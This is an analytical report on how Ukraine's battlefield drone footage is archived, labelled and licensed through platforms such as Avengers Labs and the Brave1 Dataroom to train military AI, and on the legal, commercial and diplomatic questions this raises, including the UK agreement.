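# Ukraine's battlefield drone footage as training data for military AI

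## The footage archive and how it becomes training data

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian drone crews have filmed the war from the air on an unprecedented scale, and Ukrainian organisations have stored millions of hours of the video. Some of it is now used to train artificial intelligence. People label the tanks, guns and soldiers in individual images, and a computer program learns from many such examples to find similar objects in new video. Most armies have to use substitutes. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported early in 2026 that Western developers work with satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets. This largely explains why allied governments and companies want the Ukrainian material.

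### OCHI and its archive

OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system whose name means "eyes", holds one of the largest known collections of drone footage. Its team built it in 2022 to give commanders an overview of their part of the battlefield by showing the video from all nearby drone crews on a single screen. Once the system was in use, the team realised that the recordings could serve as a record of the war and began to keep them. The idea of using them to train AI came later.

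Almost everything public about the archive goes back to one interview that OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, gave Reuters in December 2024. *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024) reported his figures: feeds from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews, 2 million hours (228 years) of battlefield video since 2022, and five or six terabytes of new material a day on average. Dmitriev called the footage "food for the AI". He thought it could teach models to spot targets and understand combat tactics, and that a program could use it to work out which angles and trajectories make a weapon most effective. He was in talks with representatives of some of Ukraine's allies who had shown an interest in OCHI, but declined to give details.

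Dmitriev is the only source for these numbers, but they are consistent with each other. Five and a half terabytes a day over roughly 1,000 days of war comes to 5.5 million gigabytes, which would fit on a few hundred large hard disks. That is a little under 3 gigabytes for each of the 2 million hours, about the size of an hour of compressed high-definition video.

The archive's ownership is not public. Hunder described OCHI as a non-profit founded by Dmitriev, but did not say who holds the rights to the video, who could license it, or whether the Defence Ministry could order or forbid its release. The only visible tie to the ministry comes from *Food for AI*, a retelling of the interview by the Ukrainian technology outlet dev.ua, which calls Dmitriev an adviser to the ministry as well as OCHI's founder. The wire text, printed in full in ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train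 AI models*, calls him only its founder. Even if dev.ua is right, one man's advisory post would not give the ministry control over the footage. No later reporting has come to light on how the talks with allies went, or on who would have had the authority to sign an agreement.

### DELTA and Avengers

The ministry's own video takes a different and much better documented route, mainly through DELTA. This battle-management system gathers reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors, scouts and allies on a shared digital map, which soldiers open on a phone or tablet. According to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the volunteer group Aerorozvidka started DELTA in 2016 and the ministry took it over in 2023.

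Live drone video enters DELTA through Vezha, its streaming component. A battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces built an early version for its own needs. The innovation centre of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and two other streaming teams then developed a common platform, according to the ministry's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible* (October 2024). So the ministry has had its own live-video service alongside OCHI since at least October 2024.

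Avengers is the ministry's AI system for detecting enemy equipment and troops in video. Vezha relies on it to find targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Avengers also processes video from surveillance cameras on the ground. Hunder noted that by the end of 2024 the ministry credited it with spotting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. OCHI is a non-profit's viewing system with an archive attached, while DELTA is the state's map and the data flowing into it. The ministry says most of its training images come from DELTA, and there is no public evidence that they include OCHI's 2 million hours of footage.

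### From raw video to a working detector

The fullest public account of how the ministry's team makes a detector is Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025). Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

Engineers first choose which images to use. Video often contains 30 still images, or frames, per second, and neighbouring frames are so alike that the second adds almost nothing. Long stretches of a reconnaissance flight show empty fields. Engineers therefore want frames that differ in season, light, resolution, altitude and type of target.

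Annotators then have to label each frame, usually by drawing a box round every object of interest and naming it from a fixed list. The Avengers team found in 2022 that no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, and the ministry had too few people to label it all, so volunteers and private companies did much of the work. Different groups label differently, and if one marks a vehicle under a camouflage net and another skips it, the model is trained on contradictory labels for the same kind of image. The team therefore wrote standards that covered, among other things, resolution, seasonal variation and metadata (the information stored with an image, such as place and time). The result was what Bondar calls a "universal military data set", uniform enough for engineers to filter. A drone manufacturer can, for example, request only footage from a certain altitude and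 camera type.

Most Ukrainian developers then take a free open-source model and retrain it on battlefield data, Bondar told Breaking Defense in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). For each annotated frame, the software predicts its own boxes and names and compares them with the annotator's. It slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many passes over the whole collection, the weights encode patterns found in the images, and the model can run without them.

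The Avengers team came to prefer many small models over one large one, because each small model was more accurate on its own type of footage. Imagery from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may be useless for an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small craft that a pilot steers into its target using its camera. The sector of the front can matter too, since a line of dugouts looks different from open ground that infantry cross on foot. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range is a different task from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal video at night differs from daylight video.

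A model can score well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so the team tests it on a separate validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given Russian tank, this set includes images of the tank in other paint colours, in camouflage, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. If frames from one flight end up in both sets, the model is tested on images nearly identical to those it trained on, and its score is too high.

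A model that passes the test can run inside DELTA or on a drone. Inside DELTA, it analyzes live streams at 30 or more frames a second, with millions of pixels in each frame, which takes a lot of computing power. When Bondar described the system in early 2025, Vezha's operators rationed that power. The software ranked live streams by how much was happening in them, and the team reserved detailed post-flight analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage, which is hardest for people to interpret. On a drone, the model has to fit on a small, cheap chip. Developers export the finished model in encrypted form so that Russian engineers who recover a wreck cannot easily copy it. The training data stays on government computers.

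The team then has to repeat much of this work because the data ages. Avengers began with footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian highways while Russian columns were driving down them. When Russian forces withdrew from the north in 2022, that traffic stopped in most areas, and the models trained on it lost much of their use within months. Since then, the changes have been smaller and more frequent, such as new netting, decoys, paint or types of drone. Ukrainian defence executives told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and now sometimes needed two or three days. Those executives had a commercial interest in conveying urgency, but the roadside footage also shows how quickly data can become outdated. For target recognition, a steady supply of new frames therefore matters more than the size of the archive. An ally given a copy of OCHI's 2022–2024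 video would have a fine record of how the war was fought but would still need fresh images to keep a detector current. Age is probably less of a problem for Dmitriev's other proposed use, the study of tactics and weapon effects.

### How little of the video carries labels

In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that Ukrainian defence companies could train models on its Avengers Labs platform under licence. The platform holds 5 million annotated frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, and the ministry keeps adding more.

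At an assumed 30 frames a second, the 5 million annotated frames in Avengers Labs equal about 46 hours of video. OCHI's 2 million hours contain about 216 billion frames at the same rate, or 43,200 for every annotated frame in Avengers Labs. The two collections are separate, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of OCHI's video anyone has labelled, but it gives a rough sense of how much more video is filmed than labelled.

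If an annotator needs 30 seconds per frame, which is quick for a busy scene, labelling the 5 million frames would take some 42,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. Labelling every frame of the OCHI archive would take around 900,000 person-years. Nobody would do that, since most frames repeat their neighbours, but even one frame per second leaves 7.2 billion images and 30,000 person-years of work. Storage, by comparison, takes a few hundred disks. Software that proposes boxes reduces the work a good deal, though a person still has to correct them.

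"Walrus", another drone developer for the National Guard, described the same bottleneck, telling Euromaidan Press that the challenge was less raw data than properly labelled and cleaned data. The developer called labelling and cleaning, along with training itself, the most expensive and slowest parts of the work. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, however, credited his system's performance to training on "millions" of videos as well as to the quality of the training. Both could be right if Lancelot has found a cheap way to label footage, but Hipp did not say whether it has.

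### What a 70% detection rate leaves out

The ministry used the Avengers Labs dataset to train the detector that now runs in DELTA. The ministry says the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. Earlier in 2026, UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* gave a figure of roughly 50,000 streams without specifying a period, so the apparent doubling may partly reflect different ways of counting.

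A detection rate, which engineers call recall, is the share of real targets that the system finds. If 1,000 enemy vehicles and soldiers appear in the video, a system with a 70% rate marks 700 and misses 300. Recall does not measure how often the system marks something that is not a target. Measuring that requires precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If the system finds the same 700 targets and raises 100 false alarms, its precision is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. With 700 false alarms, precision is 700 out of 1,400, or 50%, and half the alarms are for objects such as tractors, wrecks or shadows. The ministry could truthfully report 70% in either case, and it has published the rate without a figure for false alarms.

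Developers can also trade one measure for the other. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and its operators choose the score above which it raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the system finds more real targets but also mistakes more objects, such as tractors, for targets. The volume of video makes this worse, because footage with no targets in it can only produce false alarms. One false alarm in every tenth stream would add up to 10,000 a month.

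It is also unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. "All enemy targets" can only mean those that somebody knew about, presumably because a human analyst marked them, so a well-hidden gun that both the analyst and the software missed is not counted. The ministry also hasn't broken the figure down by type of target. A tank in an open field is much easier to detect than a soldier under trees, and an average of 70% could hide a high rate for the first and a poor one for the second. Even with these gaps, the system can greatly help an analyst who would otherwise watch thousands of streams unaided, since a person checks each detection before anyone acts on it.

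### Drones that act on what they detect

That check is weaker when the detector is mounted on the weapon. In early 2025 a person chose the target, and the AI flew only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Bondar estimated in a CSIS report that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such drones were rare. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it produced roughly 2 million drones of all kinds. A Ukrainian manufacturer complained in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and the Institute for the Study of War concluded that June that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

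Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reported in October that a Ukrainian company that grew rich selling cameras for watching pets at home now fits FPV drones with AI image recognition. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence listed two of the most common scenarios for models trained on the Avengers data. One is the final approach after an operator has acquired a target. In the other, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", so a person chooses the area but the software chooses the object within it. The ministry did not specify whether the mission logic includes a strike without a further human decision, and the phrase could cover either a drone that reports back or one that attacks. If the drone attacks, a false alarm could cause a strike on something that isn't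 a target, rather than just making an operator check a screen unnecessarily.

Russia may have gone as far or further. In The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar discussed her conclusion that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported in October 2026 that the Russian defence ministry now gives drone developers access to data on the combat use of drones. Ukraine's lead in organising its footage has therefore narrowed since the start of the year. Coordinated systems are further off. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, told AP in 2026 that AI can already automate parts of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and that a networked battlefield of smart weapons could arrive within three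 to five years.

### Points for hits, and for data

All of this depends on units at the front passing their video on, and Ukraine pays them to do something close to that. Its digital ministry introduced a points scheme in 2024 that works much like a video game. A unit earns points for confirmed kills and for the confirmed destruction of vehicles and equipment, spends them on drones, jammers and other weapons in an online marketplace, and sees its place on a monthly leaderboard. Mykhailo Fedorov, who then ran that ministry, gave the details in August 2025 to Hunder, in *Ukraine touts ‘priceless’ battlefield data as key to West’s support*. Units had by then received about 500,000 drones in exchange for points. (Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026 and had left that post by July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Our state became further from victory*.)

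Fedorov said openly that the scheme "stimulates units to kill more, to share data", and officials later use the data to judge which weapons and methods work. A crew earns nothing for a hit that nobody can document, so it has a reason to record the strike and hand over the evidence. The rewards leave units better armed, and they go on to make and record more strikes.

The scheme favours footage of successful attacks on targets that carry points. This footage is useful for training a detector, but a model also needs many examples of things it should ignore, such as farm trucks. Crews earn no points for footage of a miss or of a farm truck they rightly left alone. The ministry can fill this gap with ordinary reconnaissance video, which reaches DELTA whether or not anyone scores. It has not disclosed whether its labellers do this, or how much of the 5 million frames shows things that are not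 targets.

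## Ukraine's own platforms for outside developers

Ukraine went from describing its combat data as something to trade to licensing companies to train on it in about a year. In August 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards", a loose reply to President Trump, who had told President Zelensky that February that he had no cards. Fedorov told Hunder that demand for the data was "incredibly high" but that Kyiv was "very careful" about sharing it and was still working out its policy.

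In January 2026, days after he became defence minister, Fedorov promised to build a system on which allies could train their own software, as Hunder reported in *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* (2026). That wording implied that allies would train their models within the system and not receive a copy of the data. The Cabinet of Ministers adopted the rules, Resolution No. 310, on 12 March. By August the first Ukrainian companies had signed licences for the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, and on 24 August Britain signed an agreement for access, according to Janes (2026).

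Ukraine announced another platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, one day after Fedorov's promise to allies became public. The two platforms are easy to confuse, but they hold different data and are open to different users.

### The Brave1 Dataroom

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, built the Dataroom with Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services. So far, the Dataroom's purpose is limited to software for interceptor drones. Ukraine wants these to find and hit Russia's Shahed-type attack drones with little help from a pilot. Ukraine's then commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January that Russia could make more than 400 of the attack drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported that developers would train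 and test the interceptor software on the military's own records of Russian aerial threats. Those records include ordinary and thermal images from several kinds of sensor, in different weather and light, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026). Fedorov said he planned to add other areas later.

At launch, the Dataroom admitted only Ukrainian companies, mainly because the data is so sensitive, and developers have to pass a security screening. Fedorov said on 12 May that more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models, figures reported in The Insider's *General AI*. If each model belongs to one company, some of the companies had probably not started training one. The figures also don't show how many of the models have flown on an interceptor.

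The platform runs on Palantir's infrastructure, as Defense News' *Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor* (2026) noted. Palantir's work in Ukraine extends well beyond this project, and more than half a dozen government agencies use its technology. In May, Fedorov said Palantir's joint projects with the ministry included analyzing air attacks and processing intelligence. Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) reported that the company's software also helps plan strikes deep inside Russia.

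### Avengers Labs and Resolution No. 310

The Defence Ministry's innovation centre, which also develops DELTA, built the ministry's own platform, Avengers Labs. Unlike the Dataroom, Avengers Labs covers ground targets as well as aerial ones. The law firm Asters gives the most detailed public account of the rules in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026).

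Formally, Resolution No. 310 starts an "experimental project". Under it, the ministry lets outsiders use its software to train, configure, test and assess AI models. A company can qualify in several ways:

- it supplies the ministry's procurement agency;
- it holds a state defence contract;
- the state has recognised it as critical to the needs of the armed forces;
- it appears in the electronic register of bidders and contractors for state contracts.

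A company that meets one of these conditions sends a proposal, in any format, to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, with proof that it qualifies, is under no sanctions and has no links to Russia. The ministry also excludes companies that own businesses in Russia or operate in occupied territory. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. If the company passes, the ministry starts work on an access agreement.

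Each agreement must specify where and for how long the company may use the software, and whether it has to pay. It must state that the permission is non-exclusive, so that the ministry can give competitors the same access. It must also cover confidentiality, how the ministry will monitor compliance, liability for breaches, how the parties will settle disputes, and whether the company may use subcontractors. Ukrainian companies may use the software for free, while the price for foreign companies is set in each agreement.

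Foreign defence authorities can get access separately, through a treaty with Ukraine or an agreement on access to the software. The resolution excludes Russia, states with seriously deficient controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, states under EU restrictions on transfers of military goods, and those on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. It does not require the foreign state to be an ally, and many neutral countries would qualify, so the government's choice of partners is a political decision made agreement by agreement. A foreign start-up that has never sold anything to the Ukrainian government would probably find it easiest to get access through its own defence ministry.

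The resolution forbids giving any user direct access that would let them extract, copy, transfer or publish the ministry's images and video. The ministry may export what the project produces only with authorisation from the State Export Control Service.

### What the March decision opened

In *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Ritters (2026) made two errors in describing the March decision as creating an online portal that gave allied governments and companies "direct access" to more than 2 million hours of drone footage.

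Dmitriev gave that number in December 2024 for OCHI's separate archive. By June 2026 it was also out of date, since OCHI would have added roughly another million hours at the rate he described.

On the day of the decision, Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said the project would let manufacturers train models "without granting direct access to sensitive databases", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine probably encouraged the mistaken belief that access was direct with its headline, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, although the text beneath it described the same restriction. In March, partner states had only the legal possibility of access, and each still had to negotiate an agreement.

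### What can leave a locked platform

The case for keeping the frames on the ministry's computers is strong but limited. Anyone who has a copy of a video can copy it again, and Ukraine could never be sure of getting it back. If the frames stay with the ministry, it can watch how a company uses them and cut off access if the company breaks the terms.

A drone can't use a model that stays in a data centre, so the model's weights have to leave, and each drone that runs the model carries a copy to the front. Encrypting them offers some protection if Russia recovers a wreck, but much less against a developer or partner who holds the key.

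The weights are far too small to contain the archive. Suppose a detector has 10 million weights of two bytes each, a plausible size for a model on a cheap chip. The whole model is then 20 megabytes, which is four bytes per frame for an archive of 5 million frames, about enough to store four letters of text.

Research on computer vision has shown that models can still retain particular images. Researchers can often tell whether a picture was in a training set, because models tend to make smaller errors on pictures they trained on. They have reconstructed recognisable training pictures from the weights of small classifiers trained on a few hundred images, and have made image generators produce near-copies of training pictures, mostly ones that occurred many times in the data. A detector trained on millions of varied frames is harder to attack this way, because it outputs boxes and names rather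 than pictures, and because engineers who discard near-identical frames also remove much of the repetition that leads to copying. Someone with the weights might be able to confirm that an unusual frame was in the dataset, but would be unlikely to recover much of the footage.

The greater risk is that the weights reveal what the detector can and cannot find. Anyone who has them can run the model in private, as often as they like, on their own pictures. A Russian engineer could photograph one tank under ten kinds of netting and see which ones bring the confidence score below the alarm threshold. The engineer could also use the weights to calculate which small changes to an image lower the score most, then look for a paint pattern with the same effect. Patterns that work on a screen often fail outdoors, where angle and distance keep changing. Those that do work often also work against other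 models trained on similar data, so one company's leak could weaken its competitors' detectors. The model's list of object names also suggests which types of equipment Ukraine has enough footage to recognise.

A friendly government could instead run an exported detector over its own drone video and keep the boxes and names it produces. People would have to correct the mistakes, but the government would have a rough labelled dataset without copying any Ukrainian footage. The ban on extraction doesn't obviously cover this use.

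Ukraine still controls the supply of new frames. Because detectors go out of date, a partner that wants a current one has to come back to the ministry, which can refuse. This gives Ukraine the most leverage when targets change quickly, and less when the target is a tank in the open, whose outline may stay the same for decades. The locked platform gives Ukraine good control over the footage and future training, but once a model has left the platform, Ukraine depends mostly on the contract.

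### Who has rights over a finished model

Dataset owners who want to restrict use or redistribution rely on contracts because Ukrainian law gives datasets little protection of their own. Ukraine has no equivalent of the EU's special right protecting databases, as Ognevyuk (2026) explains in *Intellectual Property 2026*. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of data but not the data itself, and trade secret law protects data only while it is not publicly accessible.

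According to Asters, Resolution No. 310 counts AI models developed in the project as military-purpose goods, along with programs and databases. This makes it hard for a company to argue that a file of model weights is ordinary software and needs no export permit.

The public documents leave most other questions to access agreements that the ministry has not published. It is unclear whether the company or the state owns the weights, or whether the company must give the ministry a copy. It is also unclear whether a company may keep using a model after its licence ends, retrain it on other data, or build it into a product for a third country. In March, Fedorov presented the project as an exchange in which partners get realistic training data and Ukraine gets faster progress on autonomous systems. If partners have no duty to return models or test results, Ukraine would depend on them choosing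 to sell or give it something useful.

Two newer sets of rules may fill part of the gap. In July 2026 a procedure for licensing state-owned intellectual property came into force. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), Ukrainian and foreign companies can apply for licences, usually for a fee. At least a quarter of the fee must go to the inventors, and a licence may permit sublicences. The firm's summary does not mention AI models, and the procedure would apply to them only if the state owned them.

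The rules on arms exports may matter more. According to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026), a foreign state that receives Ukrainian military technology must guarantee not to pass it on without Ukraine's written consent, and must inform Ukraine of any modifications, including changes to software. If the government treats model weights as military technology, a partner would have to report a retrained version. Compliance would be difficult to check, because a retrained model may show little sign of where it came from. CMS's *Ukraine adopts new IP policy for the defence industrial complex* pointed out that a broader policy on defence intellectual property, also adopted in 2026, is so far a framework that depends on later regulations.

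### Palantir and Fedorov's company

The terms of the Dataroom are even less clear. EconoTimes found in November 2026 that the ministry had not disclosed who owns the datasets, what Palantir earns from the project, or whether the company can see the data, keep it or use it elsewhere. Before the Dataroom existed, the German Marshall Fund's *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine* had drawn attention to Palantir's confidential agreements with the government.

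Valerii Markus, a serviceman and popular blogger, objected in a Facebook post that dev.ua reported in *I see a disturbing picture*. He called the war data a strategic asset that Ukraine could exchange for technology, investment or political guarantees. He asked whether Ukraine was giving it away for free use of Palantir's software, and who now held the rights. Ukrainians, he wrote, were "paying with blood for data that someone else can convert into capitalization". He acknowledged that he didn't have all the information and might be wrong about the terms.

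No direct reply to Markus has come to light. The closest Palantir has come is a 2020 company blog post, which stated that it does not and cannot reuse clients' data for its own purposes. If the Dataroom agreement follows that policy, it addresses the fear that Palantir will take the images for its own use. It doesn't cover what the company's engineers learn from building software for a war, which may be worth more to Palantir. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Palantir's platforms grew out of business models that put speed, flexibility and investors' returns ahead of a state's security needs. That is a reason to publish the contract, but it is not evidence that Palantir has misused anything.

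President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on 15 July after the minister's long conflict with Syrskyi, and Fedorov's supporters protested for about a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing* (2026). On 1 September Fedorov announced a defence technology company with Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as its first major investor. The two men had met in Kyiv in May, when Fedorov was still the minister responsible for the Dataroom.

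Gonzalez (2026) warned in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* that the venture could alienate Ukraine's European supporters, because Ukrainian defence expertise was now likely to go to American firms. Euromaidan Press noted wider criticism of Palantir over its ties to Israel and the war in Gaza, and doubts in Britain about whether anyone can independently verify its safeguards for government and health data.

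Fedorov answered that Ukraine would be his priority and that the company would use his team's experience to strengthen Ukraine and help its allies. Defense News reported that he had earlier told reporters that Karp called after his dismissal from office to suggest doing something together, and that he asked to return to the conversation later. Karp said the company would turn Fedorov's "knowledge and understanding of modern warfare into a product for allied countries", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fedorov secures Palantir CEO investment for his new fund* (2026). In their published remarks on the venture, neither man discussed the use of state data.

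No source shows that Fedorov's company has access to Avengers Labs, the Dataroom or any other state dataset. An investment by Karp would not give it access, because the company would still have to qualify for Avengers Labs like any other applicant. But Karp was talking about knowledge, which no platform can restrict. People who ran Ukraine's data programmes know which labels proved useful, which models failed and what frontline units need next. Resolution No. 310 regulates access to software and frames, so limits on how former officials use their experience would have to come from other rules, such as those on secrecy and conflicts of interest.

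### Russia's equivalent

Fedorov's main military argument for opening the data was that Ukraine had to defeat Russia "in every technological cycle" and that outside developers would help it do so faster. In October 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry announced a similar service. Militarnyi reported that the Russian service lets developers train AI on video of FPV strikes and of flights by multicopter and fixed-wing drones. A Russian deputy defence minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, said more than 40 organisations were connected to it.

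The Russian service also has a common classification scheme, which addresses the problem of inconsistent labels that the Avengers team had to solve. Developers upload their results, and the service checks that they are complete and correctly formatted. If this works as described, Russia's ministry collects what its developers produce. Ukraine has not said publicly whether its own licences require anything similar. The description of the Russian service comes from the ministry, which has not given the number of labelled frames or any test results.

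The announcement weakens the claim that sharing keeps Ukraine ahead simply because Russia has no platform of its own. Any lead now has to come from better labels, fresher footage or more capable developers. The need for capable developers is a good reason to admit allies, whose engineers and money Russia cannot easily match. Yet each new partner also holds model weights that could leak, and Russia could now use its own system to quickly share what it learned from a leak with dozens of developers. Allies also have reason to worry about the Russian service, because Ukraine fights partly with Western vehicles. Russian strike video presumably shows many of them, and models trained on it could learn to recognise equipment that NATO armies still use.

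## Two routes abroad: Britain's agreement and an American footage library

Britain was the first foreign state to gain access to Avengers Labs, under a published declaration. Two months earlier, an American company had begun offering half a million hours of labelled drone video from the war, but its chief executive would not say where the video came from. A developer in a NATO country can therefore seek Ukrainian war data through its own government or from a private supplier.

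### The declaration of 24 August

President Zelensky and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed the *Joint Declaration of Intent* in Kyiv on Ukraine's independence day. The two governments plan to develop models together and set up secure ways of sharing data and computing power. Companies from both countries are to work on military problems that the governments choose, and universities are to research subjects such as autonomy and synthetic data. Each side keeps sovereignty over its own data, and the results go to other allies only if both agree.

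The declaration is a statement of intent and creates no legally binding obligations. Resolution No. 310 requires a foreign defence authority to have a treaty or an access agreement, and the declaration is probably neither. The leaders promised further arrangements "within the next few months", but neither government appears to have published an access agreement.

Britain mainly offers expertise in return. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* listed universities, researchers, technology companies and the "third largest" AI ecosystem in the world. Lunden (2026), in *UK gets its hands on Ukraine’s Avengers AI data*, suggested that a country at war may lack the research institutions to make full use of what it learns in combat, and that British ones could help. The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled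 military capabilities* found no sign of funding behind the deal.

DroneXL (2026) described a British decision about missiles as part of what Ukraine received in exchange for its data. Britain had just cleared the manufacturer MBDA to release classified information on British components of SCALP, a long-range cruise missile, so that Ukraine could assemble it locally. The British government announced this decision and the data agreement together but did not make either conditional on the other. They may have been part of the same negotiation, but there is no public evidence that Ukraine traded data for the missile information.

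The deal was also less novel than Defence Secretary Wes Streeting suggested in September, when he called it "world-first access to real battlefield data". *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April, promising to give German partners data from DELTA to train their models. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had never let a foreign country use the machine-learning platform itself.

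### Up to twelve companies

On 25 September the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. It was especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable, as often happens under jamming. Livingstone reported that the platform's usual ban on downloading the dataset would apply to the British companies. Ukraine's ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering people still fighting.

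The ministry has not said how long the delay is, although even a few weeks could leave some frames out of date. It is also unclear what it removes when it anonymises a frame. Coordinates and unit names are easy to delete from the metadata, but a recognisable village or a soldier's face is harder to hide without making the image less useful for training.

In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that a defence source confirmed Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions". Ukraine labelled the frames for target identification, but "decision support" could mean anything from sorting alerts to recommending a strike.

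A British tender from early September shows where a detector of this kind might be used. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* sought software that detects military objects for autonomous drones operating in a swarm. The ministry planned to choose suppliers by testing their models, and to start the last stage of the work in early 2027. The sponsor was the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. When the platform opened to companies that month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it the kind of partnership "the Taskforce was set up to drive", presumably meaning the same body. The tender does not mention Ukrainian data. But in October the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Британские автономные рои дронов готовят к войне с помощью базы данных* (2026) that British companies would use the data to train AI for autonomous swarms.

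### The fibre-optic pilot

In the August announcement, the government also named three British start-ups running pilot projects (Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral) and described two projects. In one, the two countries will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots, which could make it easier to fit a capable detector on a small aircraft. The other uses buried fibre-optic cable as a sensor. The government said a defence site in Britain was about to install it to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence", and named airports, prisons, railways and energy plants as possible later sites.

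The government did not say which company was working on which project, but DroneXL attributed the cable to Sintela, and the cable fits the company's main product. According to the Association of Pacific Ports' *About Sintela*, the company's equipment can turn ordinary fibre-optic cable, including telecoms cable already in use, into a sensing network. In this technique, called distributed acoustic sensing, a laser sends short pulses down the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. Nearby footsteps or digging stretch the fibre slightly, which changes the returning light.

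The delay before the light returns gives the location. Light takes about 10 nanoseconds to travel one metre along the fibre and back, so an echo from the far end of a 10-kilometre cable arrives after about 100 microseconds. The whole cable can therefore be checked thousands of times a second. Software then has to work out whether a vibration came from a person, a lorry, an animal or the rain.

Drone video can't train that software on its own, because it doesn't record how the ground shook. The British government said the project "uses Ukrainian data and UK technology", but has not specified the kind of data. The most directly useful kind would be vibration recordings from cables in Ukraine, labelled as footsteps, vehicles or digging. Sound recordings are another possibility. techUK, a trade association, has described Mind Foundry's work on detecting drones by sound, though that is a different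 task from detecting footsteps through a cable. Video could help if a camera in Ukraine filmed the ground above a cable to show what caused each vibration, or if cameras at the British base used a detector to check the cable's alarms.

The data may not have come from Avengers Labs. The British government said that platform's data came from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, and did not mention cables or microphones. The pilot was about to begin when the leaders signed the declaration, a month before the ministry invited companies to apply for the platform. The declaration gave priority to "practical cooperation already underway", so the developers probably obtained their data under an earlier arrangement, whose terms are not public.

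Some of the coverage was less careful. *Burnham to Use Ukrainian Military Tech to 'Protect UK Bases From Protesters'* (Williamson, 2026), published by the left-wing outlet Novara Media, called the technology Ukrainian in its headline, although the government had described it as British. A news summary in AInauten's *UK to use Ukraine battlefield data to train AI* likewise put stopping protesters first. Both were right about that purpose, since the government had listed protesters among the people the system is meant to keep out.

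No named campaign group or lawyer appears to have published a detailed objection yet, but the likely objection is that Ukrainians collected this data to survive an invasion, and those who supported sharing it with an ally could reasonably have expected the ally to use it against Russia or to defend other countries. In this project it helps guard a British base against British citizens, some of whom may be protesting against their own government's military policy. The declaration covers only armed forces and military capabilities, so sensors at prisons and railways would go beyond what the two leaders signed. The accompanying announcement was much broader, and suggested that the technology could "revolutionise all parts of public life".

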